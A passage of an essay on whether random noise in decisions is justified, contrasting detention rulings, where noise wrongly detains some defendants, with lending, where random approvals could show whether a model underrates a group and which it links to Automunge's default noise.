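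Noise is harder to justify in detention decisions. Suppose a court's rule would release 800 of 1,000 defendants and detain 200, and noise reverses 5% of the decisions in each group. The court then releases 10 people whom the rule would detain, and detains 40 whom the rule would release. Those 40 people lose their liberty, and the chance of release they had in the draw does not compensate them, because without the noise the court would have released them all.

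Courts use guidelines and appeals to limit the luck of getting a harsh or a lenient judge, and the existence of that luck gives them no reason to add more. The randomness could be made one-sided, so that it can release people but never detain them. This would eliminate the 40 detentions but keep the 10 releases, along with any risk to the public and the complaint of everyone who stayed in custody with the same record as those released.

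Few people object to random assignment in clinical trials, where doctors do not know which treatment is better, patients consent, and the results help later patients. Random approvals in lending could have a similar benefit. A bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If it approved a random sample of them, it could find out, and might discover that its model underrates a group. The bank would have to record which approvals were random and how likely each one was. It would also need to approve some people well below its cutoff, which almost never happens with Automunge's default noise.
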